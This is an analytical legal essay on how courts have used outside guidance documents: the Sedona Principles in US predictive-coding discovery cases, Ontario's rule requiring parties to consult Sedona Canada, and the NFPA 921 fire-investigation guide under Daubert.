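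The plaintiffs also argued that the software had to pass the *Daubert* test. Peck answered that the test governs expert evidence at trial, and that an e-mail's admissibility does not depend on how somebody found it. If he is right, a judge never has to ask under Rule 702 whether recognized standards govern a search method in discovery. Judges would then rely more on the broadly worded discovery rules and on guidance such as Sedona's.

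The plaintiffs took their objections to the district judge, Andrew Carter, who upheld the ruling in April 2012 under a lenient standard of review. Law Journal Newsletters' *Judge Peck's Predictive Coding Decision in Da Silva Moore OK'd* (2012) reports that Carter found no basis to call Peck's conclusion "clearly erroneous or contrary to law". He also described the rulings as well reasoned, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Another Step Forward*.

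### The attempt to remove the judge

That same month, the plaintiffs asked Peck to step aside. They said his public support for the technology made him look partial, but did not accuse him of actual bias. In an October 2011 article, he had told lawyers to take the article itself as a sign of judicial approval until a court ruled on the method.

Peck set out the facts in a second opinion with the same title, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, June 2012). In the week before the main hearing, he had spoken on seven panels at LegalTech, a New York trade show. Recommind, the maker of MSL's software, was one of the show's 39 sponsors. Two of the panels included Ralph Losey, the lawyer who had collected the first opinions citing the Proclamation. Losey's firm represented MSL, and he had helped draft MSL's search protocol. Peck had received teaching fees for some conferences since 2011, including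 this one. In an online seminar that January, he said he had told MSL's lawyers that they must have thought they had "died and went to Heaven" when the case came to him. When the moderator suggested that the plaintiffs' alternative had been to ask for his recusal, Peck replied, "No doubt."

Peck refused to withdraw. He wrote that he had never discussed the case with Losey, whom he knew only from the Sedona Conference and similar events, and that nobody had told him at the January hearing about Losey's part in the protocol. Recommind had not paid him or sponsored his panels, although several of its competitors had sponsored sessions where he spoke. The plaintiffs had known about his article since December and had then proposed their own computer-assisted protocol, with two training rounds of 16,555 documents each. Their consultant had issued a press release celebrating the ruling. Mondaq's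 *Judge Refuses Recusal in Da Silva Moore* notes that Peck also found that the request came too late. According to Cullen and Dykman's *Judge Peck Denies Da Silva Moore Plaintiffs' Formal Request for Recusal*, he pointed out that the judicial code of conduct encourages judges to teach.

In November, Carter (2012) agreed in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe SA* that neither the conferences nor the acquaintance with Losey required recusal. He added that predictive coding "does not inherently favor one party". The plaintiffs then asked the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, which *In re Monique Da Silva Moore* (2013) denied because they had not met the demanding standard for one.

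The result is hard to fault on these facts. The plaintiffs had agreed to the technology, and MSL had agreed to show them its training documents. But the courts decided only whether a fully informed observer would doubt this judge's fairness. They had no reason to consider whether a circle of judges, vendors and specialist lawyers who meet at the same conferences can settle what counts as accepted practice before outsiders have a say. Carter's remark about predictive coding fairly describes the software, but the details of a protocol, such as who labels the documents and when reviewers stop reading, can favor one side.

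### What a recall figure leaves out

The plaintiffs also complained that the protocol did not say how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample of discards before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to set a number. The recusal fight overshadowed this complaint.

Suppose a company searches 1,000,000 documents and produces 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant. Its precision is 80 percent. To estimate recall, its lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 of the other 900,000 documents and find that 24, or 1 percent, are relevant. If the same share of all 900,000 is relevant, the search missed about 9,000 relevant documents. The full collection then contains about 89,000 relevant documents, so recall is 80,000 divided by 89,000, or about 90 percent.

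Another sample might have contained a few more or fewer relevant documents. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true share of relevant documents in the discarded pile is between about 0.6 and 1.4 percent, so the search missed between about 5,400 and 12,600 of them. Recall is therefore between roughly 86 and 94 percent, assuming the count of 80,000 is exact.

Samples of about this size are common because of a standard formula, which the parties wrote into the agreement attached to Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*:

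n = X² · N · P(1 − P) / [ME² · (N − 1) + X² · P(1 − P)]

Here n is the sample size, N is the number of documents, P is the expected share that are relevant (0.5 if unknown), ME is the margin of error, and X is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With a margin of two percentage points, a collection of one million documents needs a sample of 2,395, and a collection of three million needs 2,399, the number used in *Da Silva Moore*. The two-point margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the pile, and quoting it for recall can be misleading. In the example, an error of 0.4 points in the discarded pile changes recall by about four points because the pile is so large.

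The recall figure also doesn't show which 9,000 documents the search missed. They might be copies of a newsletter, or they might include the e-mail that would decide the case. The lawyers read only one discarded document in 375, so if 20 of the missed documents are decisive, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 5 percent.

A search can also have high overall recall while missing most of the documents on one issue. If the software misses 900 of 1,000 documents about pregnancy discrimination, recall on that issue is 10 percent, but overall recall can still be 90 percent. The sample would probably contain only two or three of the missed documents.

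Two further problems arise before anyone draws a sample. The responding party's lawyers usually decide which sampled documents are relevant, so if they defined relevance too narrowly when they trained the software, they will probably repeat the mistake when they check it. Recall also covers only the documents in the search. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck excluded the e-mail of seven male colleagues whose jobs the plaintiffs wanted to compare with their own, because the plaintiffs could not explain how to search it and could question the men instead. Any relevant messages in those accounts would not have affected MSL's recall.

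Peck saw part of this difficulty when he wrote that a single "hot" document among the discards might mean retraining the software, while several documents that added nothing new might not matter. To apply that test, somebody has to read the relevant documents in the sample. MSL had agreed to let the plaintiffs do so, which was more useful to them than a percentage.

### Rio Tinto v. Vale

Three years later, Peck approved another protocol, in a dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale. Both sides wanted computer-assisted review, and Peck stressed that he was approving their agreement, not ordering them to use the method. He wrote an opinion only because specialists were so interested in the subject. He said it was by then "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a responding party use the software if it wished.

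Principle 6 appears only in a footnote, and the outcome did not depend on it. Peck quoted a 2014 Tax Court ruling, *Dynamo Holdings*, in which the judge said that courts do not normally dictate how parties respond to discovery requests. Peck noted that Principle 6 was consistent with this view.

The opinion is more useful on whether a party must reveal its seed set, a question it left open. One judge in Manhattan had required full access, while one in Indiana said he could find no authority to order it. In a Tennessee case where the judge expected complete openness, the parties later reported that some seed documents marked irrelevant were relevant. Such an error can train the software to discard similar documents, and an opponent who sees the seed set might catch it.

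Peck suggested that a requesting party could protect itself in other ways, by estimating recall at the end of the review, looking for gaps in what it received, and checking samples of the discarded documents. He also objected to holding the software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because the extra litigation could cost more than the software saved. Both points are reasonable, but an opponent who receives only a recall estimate is worse off than the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore*, who could look at the documents themselves. The Rio Tinto parties eventually agreed to disclose the unprivileged documents in their control sets, the random samples they used to measure the software's performance. In July, Peck appointed Grossman as special master for the review in a further order, *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (Peck, 2015).

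### Hyles v. New York City

Principle 6 finally mattered in a case where the requesting party wanted computer-assisted review. Pauline Hyles, a Black employee of New York City's finance department, claimed that the city had demoted her and given her job to a white man. Her lawyers asked the city to use computer-assisted review, but the city preferred keyword searches, citing the cost and doubting that the two sides could work together on a seed set.

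In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Judge Peck agreed with Hyles that computer-assisted review was generally cheaper, more efficient and better than keyword searching, and wrote that he would have liked the city to use it (Peck, 2016). In earlier cases where courts had refused to impose the software, the responding party had already spent more than $1 million on another method. New York had spent little or nothing, so that reason did not apply. Peck still refused to make the city use the software, writing that "Sedona Principle 6 controls".

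"Controls" describes binding authority, and Principle 6 is not binding. Peck also gave other grounds for his decision. Hyles's lawyers admitted that they had no authority for forcing computer-assisted review on the city, and Peck agreed with the Tax Court's view in *Dynamo Holdings*. He added that the legal standard was whether the results were reasonable and proportional, and that the city did not have to use the best tool. If Hyles could later show that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again.

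Peck would probably have reached the same result without Sedona, but he could have decided otherwise. In a 2012 Delaware case that he had described in *Rio Tinto*, a judge told both sides, without any request from them, to use predictive coding or explain why they should not, though only the defendant ended up using it. No federal rule settled who should choose the software, and Principle 6 gave Peck a ready answer. He called himself a firm believer in the principle, so he was not simply deferring to Sedona's expertise.

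Peck was also helping to revise the Sedona Principles, as the third edition's judicial participant and one of its four style editors. That edition gives four justifications for Principle 6, and the second is that courts have affirmed it. The first two decisions in the supporting footnote are Peck's own, *Hyles* and *Rio Tinto*, and *Rio Tinto* hardly relied on the principle. The footnote has better support from other judges. In Chicago, Nan Nolan said from the bench in 2012 that she believed in Principle 6 "not just because it's Sedona", but because the people producing the records know their material and have to do the work.

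### Does Principle 6 shield the party with the documents?

A month after *Hyles*, The Sedona Conference published a draft *Commentary on Defense of Process* (2016), on how to defend a search against challenge. Grossman was its editor-in-chief, and Peck was one of two judicial participants. Its Principle 3 repeats Principle 6 almost word for word. The draft adds that a search need not be perfect "or even the best available", that it should include reasonable validation, and that nobody should have to provide discovery about the search process without good cause.

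The plaintiffs' law firm Searcy Denney criticized the draft that December. Searcy Law's *E-Discovery* (2016) praises Sedona's earlier work but describes this text as an instruction book for producing parties who want to justify what they did. It questions why one side should choose the method when the federal rules expect the parties to confer. Its main concern is that the draft combines a low standard with a bar on looking into the process. It also considers the stakes high because Sedona's name "goes a long way with judges".

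He proposes a fairly modest alternative. The responding party would disclose its sample size and sampling criteria, the share of documents that are relevant, its recall and precision, the confidence level and interval, and the relevant documents in its seed set. It could still choose its own software.

The post is the opinion of a firm with an interest in the outcome, and its attack on the "best available" language is weak. The discovery rules have never required the best possible search, and few plaintiffs would want that standard applied to their own files. Its point about disclosure is harder to answer. If a requesting party must show a specific failure before it can learn how the other side searched, the worst searches may be the safest from challenge, because they leave the opponent with the least evidence.

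Sedona has since marked the draft as no longer current and asked people not to cite it. The problem remains, because the 2017 edition of the Principles has a similar rule with a test that looks stricter. The draft's test was good cause, while the test in Comment 6.b is concrete evidence of a material failure. Under Comment 6.c, a party should not have to hand over its records of the search process until its opponent shows a specific deficiency.

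Defenders of Principle 6 usually start by arguing that a large organization knows its own complicated systems best, and that an outsider who dictates a search may miss important sources or disrupt the business. This is a good reason to let the company decide how to extract its data, but it matters much less to how many of the documents discarded in the review the company should sample, or whether its opponent may see them. Peck himself observed in *Da Silva Moore* that a responding party's lawyers often do not know their own client's terminology.

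The next argument is that the responding party should be free to decide how to spend its money, because it normally pays for the search and faces sanctions if the search goes wrong. The sums can be large. An article in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) cites a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 documents cost almost $792,000. But the responding party has no reason to consider the harm to its opponent if the search misses evidence. Sharing validation figures also adds little expense once the responding party has calculated them.

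The last reply is that a judge can step in when a production proves deficient. This safeguard is real, and *Hyles* preserved it. A requesting party may notice that an expected e-mail is missing, or obtain a copy from somebody else. But a company can fail to produce thousands of documents without leaving an obvious gap. The safeguard would work much better if the requesting party routinely received the recall estimate and could read the sample of discards. Principle 6 as originally written does not rule this out, but the comments Sedona added to it are an obstacle.

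### Generative AI

With generative AI, the lawyers describe in words what counts as relevant, and a language model checks each document against that description. Some reviews may therefore have no seed set to disclose, leaving the two sides to argue about the written instructions instead. A definition of relevance that is too narrow will exclude relevant documents, as mislabeled examples would.

In the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, William Hamilton argues that large-scale human review is "no longer economically or operationally defensible in most matters". He cites industry data showing a sharp fall in the use of contract reviewers, and says that a model applies the same criteria to every document and does not get tired. The drawback of this consistency is that a model that misinterprets an instruction may miss every document of a certain kind, whereas a tired reviewer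 misses documents more or less at random. Such a gap can easily go unnoticed in an overall recall figure.

Another article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy issue, by Aron Ahmadia and colleagues, treats generative AI as computer-assisted review that uses a new technology. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which makes the software that Rio Tinto used in 2015. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend deciding before the review starts what will count as complete, without fixing a recall target for every case. They advise lawyers to test early and, if they combine several methods, to check them all with one random sample from the entire collection. This works for generative AI because a sample measures what a search missed, whatever method was used. On disclosure, they are closer to Sedona than to its critics, and advise parties to document enough to explain the process but not to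 "over-disclose".

Ahmadia and colleagues complain that federal courts have said too little about what a successful search looks like, so parties have little to measure their own searches against. One of the few rulings they cite is an April 2025 decision in the New Jersey insulin pricing litigation, which describes a validation protocol.

It is still unclear how far judges will rely on Principle 6 when the software is generative. Under the reasoning in *Hyles*, a responding party could use or refuse to use a language model, as long as the results were reasonable. But Peck added that the software might one day be so widely used that declining it would be unreasonable. A judge who accepts Hamilton's account could decide that this time has come and order a party to change its method without rejecting Principle 6. Disclosure could change sooner. If courts begin to approve validation protocols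 at the start of a case, requesting parties will receive evidence about the search without first having to prove it failed.

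## Ontario's rule requiring litigants to consult the Sedona Canada Principles

Ontario's *Rules of Civil Procedure* (1990) require litigants to consult Sedona's work, whereas no rule obliged Judge Peck to follow the Sedona principle that he wrote "controls" in *Hyles*. Ontario's Rule 29.1.03(4) applies when the two sides of a lawsuit prepare a discovery plan, a written agreement on what evidence they will exchange and when. They "shall consult and have regard to" *The Sedona Canada Principles Addressing Electronic Discovery*, a document "developed by and available from The Sedona Conference".

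The Sedona Canada Principles are the Canadian counterpart of the US Sedona Principles. An Ontario regulation requires litigants to consult a text that a private institute in Arizona publishes and can revise.

### From publication to rule

The Sedona Canada Principles were first published in 2008, and Ontario made the regulation containing the rule that same year, though the rule took effect only in 2010. Judges had little time before then to build up case law citing the principles. US federal judges began citing Sedona without such a rule, and the federal rules still contain no instruction to consult it.

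The rule was part of a wider attempt to make discovery cheaper. The Civil Rules Review Working Group's *Final Policy Report* (2025) traces the problem to 1985, when Ontario began requiring parties to disclose every document with a "semblance of relevance" to the case. By 1995 an official review had warned of "trial by information landslide". In 2003 a task force reported that discovery took up more than a quarter of lawyers' billings in about two-thirds of cases. The 2010 changes narrowed the test to plain relevance and required judges to keep discovery in proportion to the case. By naming an existing text on electronic documents, the rule-makers probably also avoided having to write one.

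Several other provinces wrote proportionality into their rules soon after the Sedona Canada Principles appeared, according to Canadian Lawyer, and Saskatchewan's court rules also refer to the principles.

### What the duty requires

The duty to consult and have regard to the Sedona Canada Principles requires parties to read them and take them into account, but not to follow their recommendations. Two small companies with a few hundred e-mails between them would meet the duty if they read Sedona's advice on electronic searches, decided that it would cost too much in their case, and agreed to sort the e-mails by hand. A lawyer who never opened the document would breach the duty, even if the resulting plan matched Sedona's advice.

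The surrounding provisions support this reading, because the rule-makers used firmer language when they wanted a particular result. Under the same rule the parties "shall agree" to a plan, and under Rule 30.02 every relevant document "shall be disclosed".

The duty is also narrow. It applies to the parties, not the judge, and only while they are preparing a plan. The rule sets no separate penalty for failing to consult Sedona Canada. If the parties fail to agree to a plan or update it as required, the court may refuse to grant relief or award costs on a discovery motion. A lawyer could argue that a plan drafted without consulting Sedona Canada does not satisfy the rule, but a judge would have to accept that argument. Since a 2018 amendment, the court can also impose its own plan for oral examinations when the parties cannot agree. Rule 29.1, including the duty to consult Sedona Canada, does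 not apply to parties under a court-imposed plan.

### How judges have used it

In *Corbett v. Corbett* (2011), Justice Brown ordered the defendants to serve an electronic discovery plan by April 29 and produce the resulting documents by May 27. They served the plan ten days late and, according to Mondaq, never produced any documents. The plaintiffs asked Brown to hold them in contempt. He cited Rule 29.1.03(4) and the Sedona Canada Principles to show that lawyers must communicate promptly about a plan, and found that the defendants' lawyer had repeatedly failed to answer reasonable letters. He set new deadlines and allowed the plaintiffs to go ahead with the contempt motion if the defendants missed them. The Principles probably did not change the result, because the defendants had broken a court order and Brown could also point to the profession's own conduct rules on answering letters.

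The principles had more influence in *L'Abbé v. Allen-Vanguard*, a 2011 dispute over a $40 million escrow fund left from a corporate takeover. Each side wanted sanctions against the other. The court started from Sedona Canada's Principle 4, under which the parties should meet early and keep talking about how to preserve, search and produce electronic records. By that standard, the court found fault with the purchaser, Allen-Vanguard, because it had not worked out how many documents it held or how hard they would be to retrieve, so the other side could not negotiate sensibly about them. But the court awarded only modest costs, and it did so under other rules, for breached production obligations and missed court deadlines.

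In *Siemens v. Sapient* (2014), a breach of contract case, the two companies exchanged their first documents without a discovery plan, and one side produced far more than the other. Siemens asked the court to impose a plan and order fuller disclosure. Donald Short, a master (a judicial officer who handles pretrial disputes), heard the case. According to the digest in the Ontario Bar Association's *Siemens Canada Ltd. v. Sapient Canada Inc* (2014), he thought discovery should start from proportionality, since "not all conceivably-relevant facts are discoverable in every case". He added the phrase "subject to the principles of proportionality" to the plan.

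Short linked that phrase to Rule 29.1.03's requirement that a plan be proportionate, so he could have added it without Sedona Canada. Law Times' *Resolve discovery plan issues yourselves, court tells lawyers* (2014) reports that he doubted whether a court should get into the technical details and raised the idea of sending such disputes to an outside referee. A judge with those doubts has good reason to want the parties to start from a published text.

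Later in 2014, in *Palmerston Grain v. Royal Bank of Canada*, Justice Mitchell went well beyond the wording of the rule, which only requires parties to consider the principles. Citing the earlier *Harris v. ATC Aviation Technical Consultants*, Mitchell held that parties are "required to comply with the Sedona Principles" and that failing to do so breaches the rules, according to the Ontario Bar Association's digest. The court's directions were milder than this holding. The parties had been unable to agree on a plan, and the court gave them directions "having regard to" the principles.

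Some summaries for lawyers describe the Sedona Canada Principles as having more legal force than the regulation gives them. JD Supra's *2014 E-Discovery Year in Review* said that the principles had been incorporated by reference into Ontario's rules. Mondaq's *New Edition of the Sedona Canada Principles for E-Discovery* repeated, without qualification, that parties must comply with them.

Ontario courts have also used Sedona documents that the rule does not name. In *Kariouk v. Pombo* (2012), the plaintiff sued for an unpaid $40,000 fee. The defendant counterclaimed for $750,000 and would not sign a discovery plan until the parties agreed on a file format. The court referred to Sedona Canada's commentary on cost containment, as the Ontario Bar Association notes, although the commentary was only persuasive authority.

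The most recent of these decisions is the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *City of Ottawa v. Rideau Transit Group General Partnership* (2025), about a transit construction project. The city claims more than $130 million and the contractor, RTG, claims more than $200 million, including about $70 million over the ash wood the city supplied. The parties had negotiated a draft discovery plan of about 86 pages but still disagreed over about 115 categories of documents.

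Associate Justice Perron mentioned Sedona once, at the start, writing that the draft plan took the principles into consideration, for example by using agreed keywords to search the files of named people (32 at the city and 23 at RTG). Perron based the rulings that followed on relevance, proportionality and earlier cases. Perron ordered RTG to produce its internal e-mails and its correspondence with subcontractors on the disputed issues. RTG had objected that this would mean hundreds of thousands of documents, but it had not run sample searches or obtained an estimate, and it had already collected about two million documents from the 23 people. Both sides also had to produce relevant minutes and resolutions of their governing bodies, and records of insurance payments. Wider reports to RTG's board and lenders could wait for the oral examinations.

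Sedona Canada influenced the earlier stage, when the lawyers agreed on whose files to search and how, without needing a judge. It did not settle any of the points they contested. The rule probably works best this way, but the decision cannot show how much the lawyers would have done anyway, since large firms search by named person and keyword even in places with no such rule.

### Which edition must the parties read?

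Ontario's rule still has its 2008 wording, although the Sedona Conference has since published *The Sedona Canada Principles Addressing Electronic Discovery, Second Edition* (2016). The rule does not name an edition or a date, and it lacks the usual phrase "as amended from time to time", which would have made clear that it covers later editions.

The rule could require litigants to consult either the 2008 text or the current edition. The 2008 text has the exact title given in the rule and is the only version the rule-makers could have examined. But the words "available from The Sedona Conference" suggest that a lawyer should use whatever the publisher currently offers, and it would be odd to make people study outdated advice about technology. Lawyers seem to have assumed that the rule means the current edition. Mondaq's article on the new edition presented its contents, such as a five-part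 test for proportionality, as guidance that Ontario parties had to follow, without discussing whether the rule covered that edition.

The second reading makes more practical sense, but it means that no public body in Ontario approved the text that litigants must now consult. Sedona's own drafters approved it, under the procedure that Withers describes. This matters fairly little if parties must only have regard to the document, because they can consider a new edition and still reject it. A judge deciding whether a party must produce a document would still apply the proportionality factors in Ontario's own Rule 29.2. But if Mitchell's statement in *Palmerston Grain* were right, Sedona could change the legal obligations of litigants across the province by publishing a new edition. Drafters of AI laws that name outside standards face the same choice.

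Ontario could have avoided the problem by naming the edition and updating the reference when a new one came out. This would have added little work, because the province has amended its civil rules dozens of times since 2008.

### A rule that many lawyers ignore

In May 2018 the Ontario Bar Association, the province's largest voluntary lawyers' association, called for abolishing the discovery-plan rule. Its *OBA Review of ULCC's Harmonized eDiscovery Civil Procedure Rules* (2018) responded to a proposal for similar rules across Canada. The association's civil litigation section had spent three years collecting opinions from members, judges and other lawyers.

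The association's first complaint was that the rule orders opponents to agree. They often fail to, which puts them in breach and gives them another dispute. If one side then needs a motion, the case can stop while they wait for it. The association also argued that the plan comes too early, because lawyers must settle the scope of discovery before they have read the other side's documents. Plaintiffs therefore push for a broad plan and defendants for a narrow one. Finally, members had not found that the rule made cases more efficient, and a number said they routinely ignored it.

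The association accepted that early planning helps in some cases, especially class actions and large commercial disputes. But judges already manage many of those cases closely, and the firms involved are used to cooperating on big document productions. The association could not find a way to identify in advance which other cases would benefit. It preferred a rule under which parties "may" agree to a plan, with quick, informal access to a judge if they cannot agree.

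This evidence is limited because the association did not publish how many members ignore the rule, and lawyers have an interest in fewer mandatory steps. But other accounts support it. Some years earlier, the electronic discovery specialist Felsky told Law Times that lawyers in general had yet to embrace discovery plans. In 2025, the Civil Rules Review Working Group agreed with The Advocates' Society, a lawyers' organization, that discovery plans and other reforms had not meaningfully reduced the cost or length of discovery and sometimes had the opposite effect.

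The complaints were about the plan, and the association did not criticize Sedona's advice. But the duty to consult Sedona Canada exists only as part of making a plan, so lawyers who skip the plan also skip the duty. Usually nobody finds out, because a court sees the plan only if one side complains, and two lawyers who have both ignored the rule have no reason to complain. The rule gave Sedona Canada a legal status that its US counterpart has never had, but it did not ensure that lawyers would read it.

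### The rule in late 2026

The consolidated rules in force from February 1, 2026 still contain Rule 29.1.03(4). The main threat to the rule is the Civil Rules Review, which Ontario launched in January 2024. The review's Working Group recommended replacing the entire discovery system. Each side would hand over the documents it relies on and sworn witness statements early in the case, and could then ask for more. The new rules would set their own minimum standard for producing documents, covering numbering, file formats and the details to list for each document. If Ontario adopts this system, the discovery-plan rule will presumably disappear, along with its reference to Sedona Canada.

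That has not happened yet. *Statement* (Downey and Morawetz, 2026), a joint announcement by the province's attorney general and its former chief justice, committed only to "exploring adoption" of the new model. It listed eleven smaller changes for 2026, none of which concerns discovery plans. A regulation filed in August dealt with appeals and the accuracy of quotations in court papers (Ontario Bar Association, *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)*, 2026). In early November, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. By the end of that month, *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario* (Semple, 2026) was asking whether a review that "started with a bang" would achieve much in the end.

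## NFPA 921, the guide that changed fire investigation evidence

Ontario's lawyers could often ignore the Sedona Canada Principles because nobody checked whether they had read them. NFPA 921, the *Guide for Fire and Explosion Investigations*, was harder for American fire investigators to ignore because opposing lawyers had good reason to check whether they had read it. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit that publishes more than 300 fire codes and standards, issued the first edition in 1992. The guide rejected many of the signs that investigators had long treated as proof of arson, such as crazed window glass and melted bed springs. It gained force in court even though many investigators fought it for years.

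### A guide, not a standard

An NFPA standard sets requirements and uses the word "shall", while a guide offers information and recommendations. *NFPA 921 and NFPA 1033 in Court* (Hewitt and McKenna, 2008) points out that NFPA 921 contains no mandatory requirements. An investigator who skips a recommended step has not broken a rule. But its companion, NFPA 1033, is a standard that sets the minimum qualifications for investigators and refers them to NFPA 921 for the basic method and most of what they need to know. The paper argues that the guide's advice becomes close to mandatory when one reads the two together.

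A technical committee writes the guide and revises it roughly every three years, and anyone can propose a change. According to the journal of the International Association of Arson Investigators (IAAI), NFPA rules require a balance of the affected interests and consensus. Consensus means substantial agreement among the affected groups, more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. A 2000 US Department of Justice report described the guide as the work of fire, engineering, legal and investigative experts. Committee members can also testify in lawsuits, as the manufacturer's expert did in *McCoy v. Whirlpool* (2003), so some of the guide's writers have a stake in how courts use it.

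### Why ruling out accidents does not prove arson

The guide runs to more than 400 pages, but its basic method is short. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, investigators first work out where the fire started. They then consider every potential ignition source in that area and explain what each would have ignited first and how. Finally, they test each explanation against the evidence and fire science. They have determined the cause only if exactly one explanation survives. Otherwise, they should say they don't know.

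Many investigators used a shortcut they called "negative corpus". If they found no accidental cause where they thought the fire had begun, they concluded that somebody had set it. But failing to find an accidental cause is not evidence that anyone set the fire. The fire may have destroyed the real source, or the investigator may have failed to recognize it or looked in the wrong place.

*Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation in the United States* (2021), from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which reviews forensic standards under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the case of Joseph Awe, whose Wisconsin pub burned in 2006. Investigators looked for the cause in the wrong place. Those working for the state and for Awe's insurer found no accidental ignition source at the spot they had identified as the origin, and the state won an arson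 conviction in 2007. A very similar burn pattern was across the room, next to an electrical panel that had lost its cover and showed clear signs of malfunction.

After the conviction, the private NFPA committee changed the guide to disapprove of negative corpus. The judge treated the change as new evidence and ordered a new trial. Awe went free when the state agreed it could not prove arson without negative corpus reasoning. He later won lawsuits against his insurer and its electrical engineer.

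### Benfield and the Daubert test

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Daubert* in 1993, a year after the guide's first edition. A lawyer who wanted to exclude the opposing fire expert now needed a benchmark to measure that expert against. Hewitt and McKenna match the guide to four of the *Daubert* factors. They say the guide describes tests an investigator can run, its drafting process resembles peer review, it counts as a standard for the technique, and the consensus behind it suggests general acceptance.

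They do not match it to the remaining factor, the error rate. *The Damned in a Flashover State*, a West Virginia law review article, reports that no published research measures how accurately investigators identify where a fire started. So even an investigator who follows the guide carefully can't tell a court how often the method gives a wrong answer.

The case that made investigators take notice began with a fire in July 1992 at Janelle Benfield's home in Sarasota, Florida. Everyone agreed that it had started on the dining room table, under a chandelier that often flickered. Benfield claimed about $92,000 for her belongings, but her insurer, Michigan Millers, refused to pay and accused her of arson. Its investigator, William Buckley, testified that he had eliminated every accidental cause and therefore concluded that somebody had set the fire.

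Benfield's lawyer built the cross-examination on NFPA 921. Buckley said he had used the scientific method but, according to Hewitt and McKenna, could not explain what it was. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *Michigan Millers Mutual Insurance Corporation v. Benfield* (1998) lists the other gaps in his work. Buckley had run no tests and taken no samples. He could not describe the chandelier or explain how he had ruled it out. He believed someone had poured lamp oil over clothes on the table, but admitted he did not know whether the bottle had held any oil. The trial judge struck his testimony, and the appeals court found no error.

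The appeals court did not mention NFPA 921 in its opinion. Benfield's lawyer had taken the questions from the guide, and *Daubert* gave the judge the power to act on the answers. The court ordered a new trial rather than ruling for Benfield, because a jury could still find arson from other evidence. The most compelling of that evidence, the court said, was a fire lieutenant's personal opinion that someone had set the fire, although the lieutenant had not found an ignition source either.

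The IAAI had argued in a brief that *Daubert* should not apply because fire investigation was "less scientific" than the evidence the Supreme Court had in mind. The judges applied the test because Buckley had presented his work as science. Some lawyers concluded that investigators should stop calling their work science. That advice stopped being useful about a year later, when the Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, scientific or not.

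### When a departure from the guide matters

Two later Eighth Circuit cases had opposite results. In *Presley v. Lakewood Engineering and Manufacturing Company* (2009), Jeannine Presley and her insurer blamed a space heater for a fire at her home in Arkansas. Their expert, Raymond Arms, said he had relied on NFPA 921. He theorized that a badly crimped wire overheated until its insulation gave off gas, a spark from the thermostat ignited the gas, and the fire spread through the heater to the carpet. He had evidence for parts of this theory, including metallurgical tests on the damaged heater, but he had not tested whether a badly crimped wire could start a fire or how much gas the insulation would release.

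Arms said that nobody could replicate the events in a laboratory and that he had constructed his theory "cognitively". He used the 2001 edition of the guide, which included a new sentence allowing investigators to test a hypothesis by reasoning as well as by experiment. The court rejected his argument and upheld the exclusion because he had not reliably applied the method he claimed to follow. The manufacturer won without a trial.

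In the Eighth Circuit case *Russell v. Whirlpool Corporation* (2012), the expert departed further from the guide and still testified. A fire had completely destroyed the Russells' house in Missouri. Their investigator, Larry Giggy, compared the damage to the stove, microwave and refrigerator and concluded that the fire had started in the refrigerator. He conceded that he had skipped many of the guide's recommended steps and said that it could not be used on a "total burn". Whirlpool confronted him with his 2008 testimony that NFPA 921 was the standard to which investigators are held. The trial judge thought his qualifications "pretty shaky" but let him testify, and the jury awarded the Russells $1,377,550.

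Whirlpool argued on appeal that Giggy's testimony had to be excluded because he had departed from NFPA 921. The court replied that it had called the guide a reliable method but had never called it the only one. An expert who claims to follow the guide must apply it properly, but Giggy had not claimed to follow it.

Presley's lawyers had complained that the trial judge held their expert to an overly rigid standard. Others could make the same complaint about how courts generally read the guide, since flexible advice can easily become a checklist. There is some support for this in *Fireman's Fund Insurance Company v. Canon U.S.A., Inc* (2005), where the Eighth Circuit wrote that NFPA 921 "requires" investigators to examine their theories against data and appropriate testing, although the guide has no mandatory language. A judge who reads it this way could exclude a sound opinion about an unusual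 fire because the expert skipped a step that would have added nothing.

The courts did not apply NFPA 921 mechanically in these decisions. In *Fireman's Fund*, the experts blamed a photocopier's heating element, but their tests bypassed its controls and produced a scorch mark without a flame. A fuse from the burned copier also showed that no current had been reaching the element. These problems would be serious under any method. In *Presley*, the court agreed that no rule requires testing in every fire case, and *Russell* confirms that an expert may use a different method from the guide's.

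This flexibility has a drawback, because an expert who calls the guide irrelevant may face less scrutiny than one who cites it and is then held to it. After *Benfield*, investigators had a similar reason to avoid the word "science". An expert who does not use the guide must still satisfy Rule 702 and will probably face questions about the guide at trial. OSAC observes that arguing that NFPA 921 is "only a guide" does little good, because the opposing lawyer can ask why the expert did not follow it.

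### How people came to call it the standard of care

No reported American decision had mentioned NFPA 921 when its second edition appeared in 1995. By October 2008, about 80 had. *Milestones in the Evolution of Standards for Fire Investigators and Litigation* (Hewitt) counts more than 135 by 2010 and about 200 by 2012. *National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) 921 in Court* (Hewitt and McKenna, 2019) counts more than 400 by 2019, plus another 60 in Canada. Far fewer decisions mention the Sedona Principles. The NFPA 921 totals include decisions such as *Russell*, in which the court refused to make the guide compulsory, but omit *Benfield*, which did as much as any case to spread its use.

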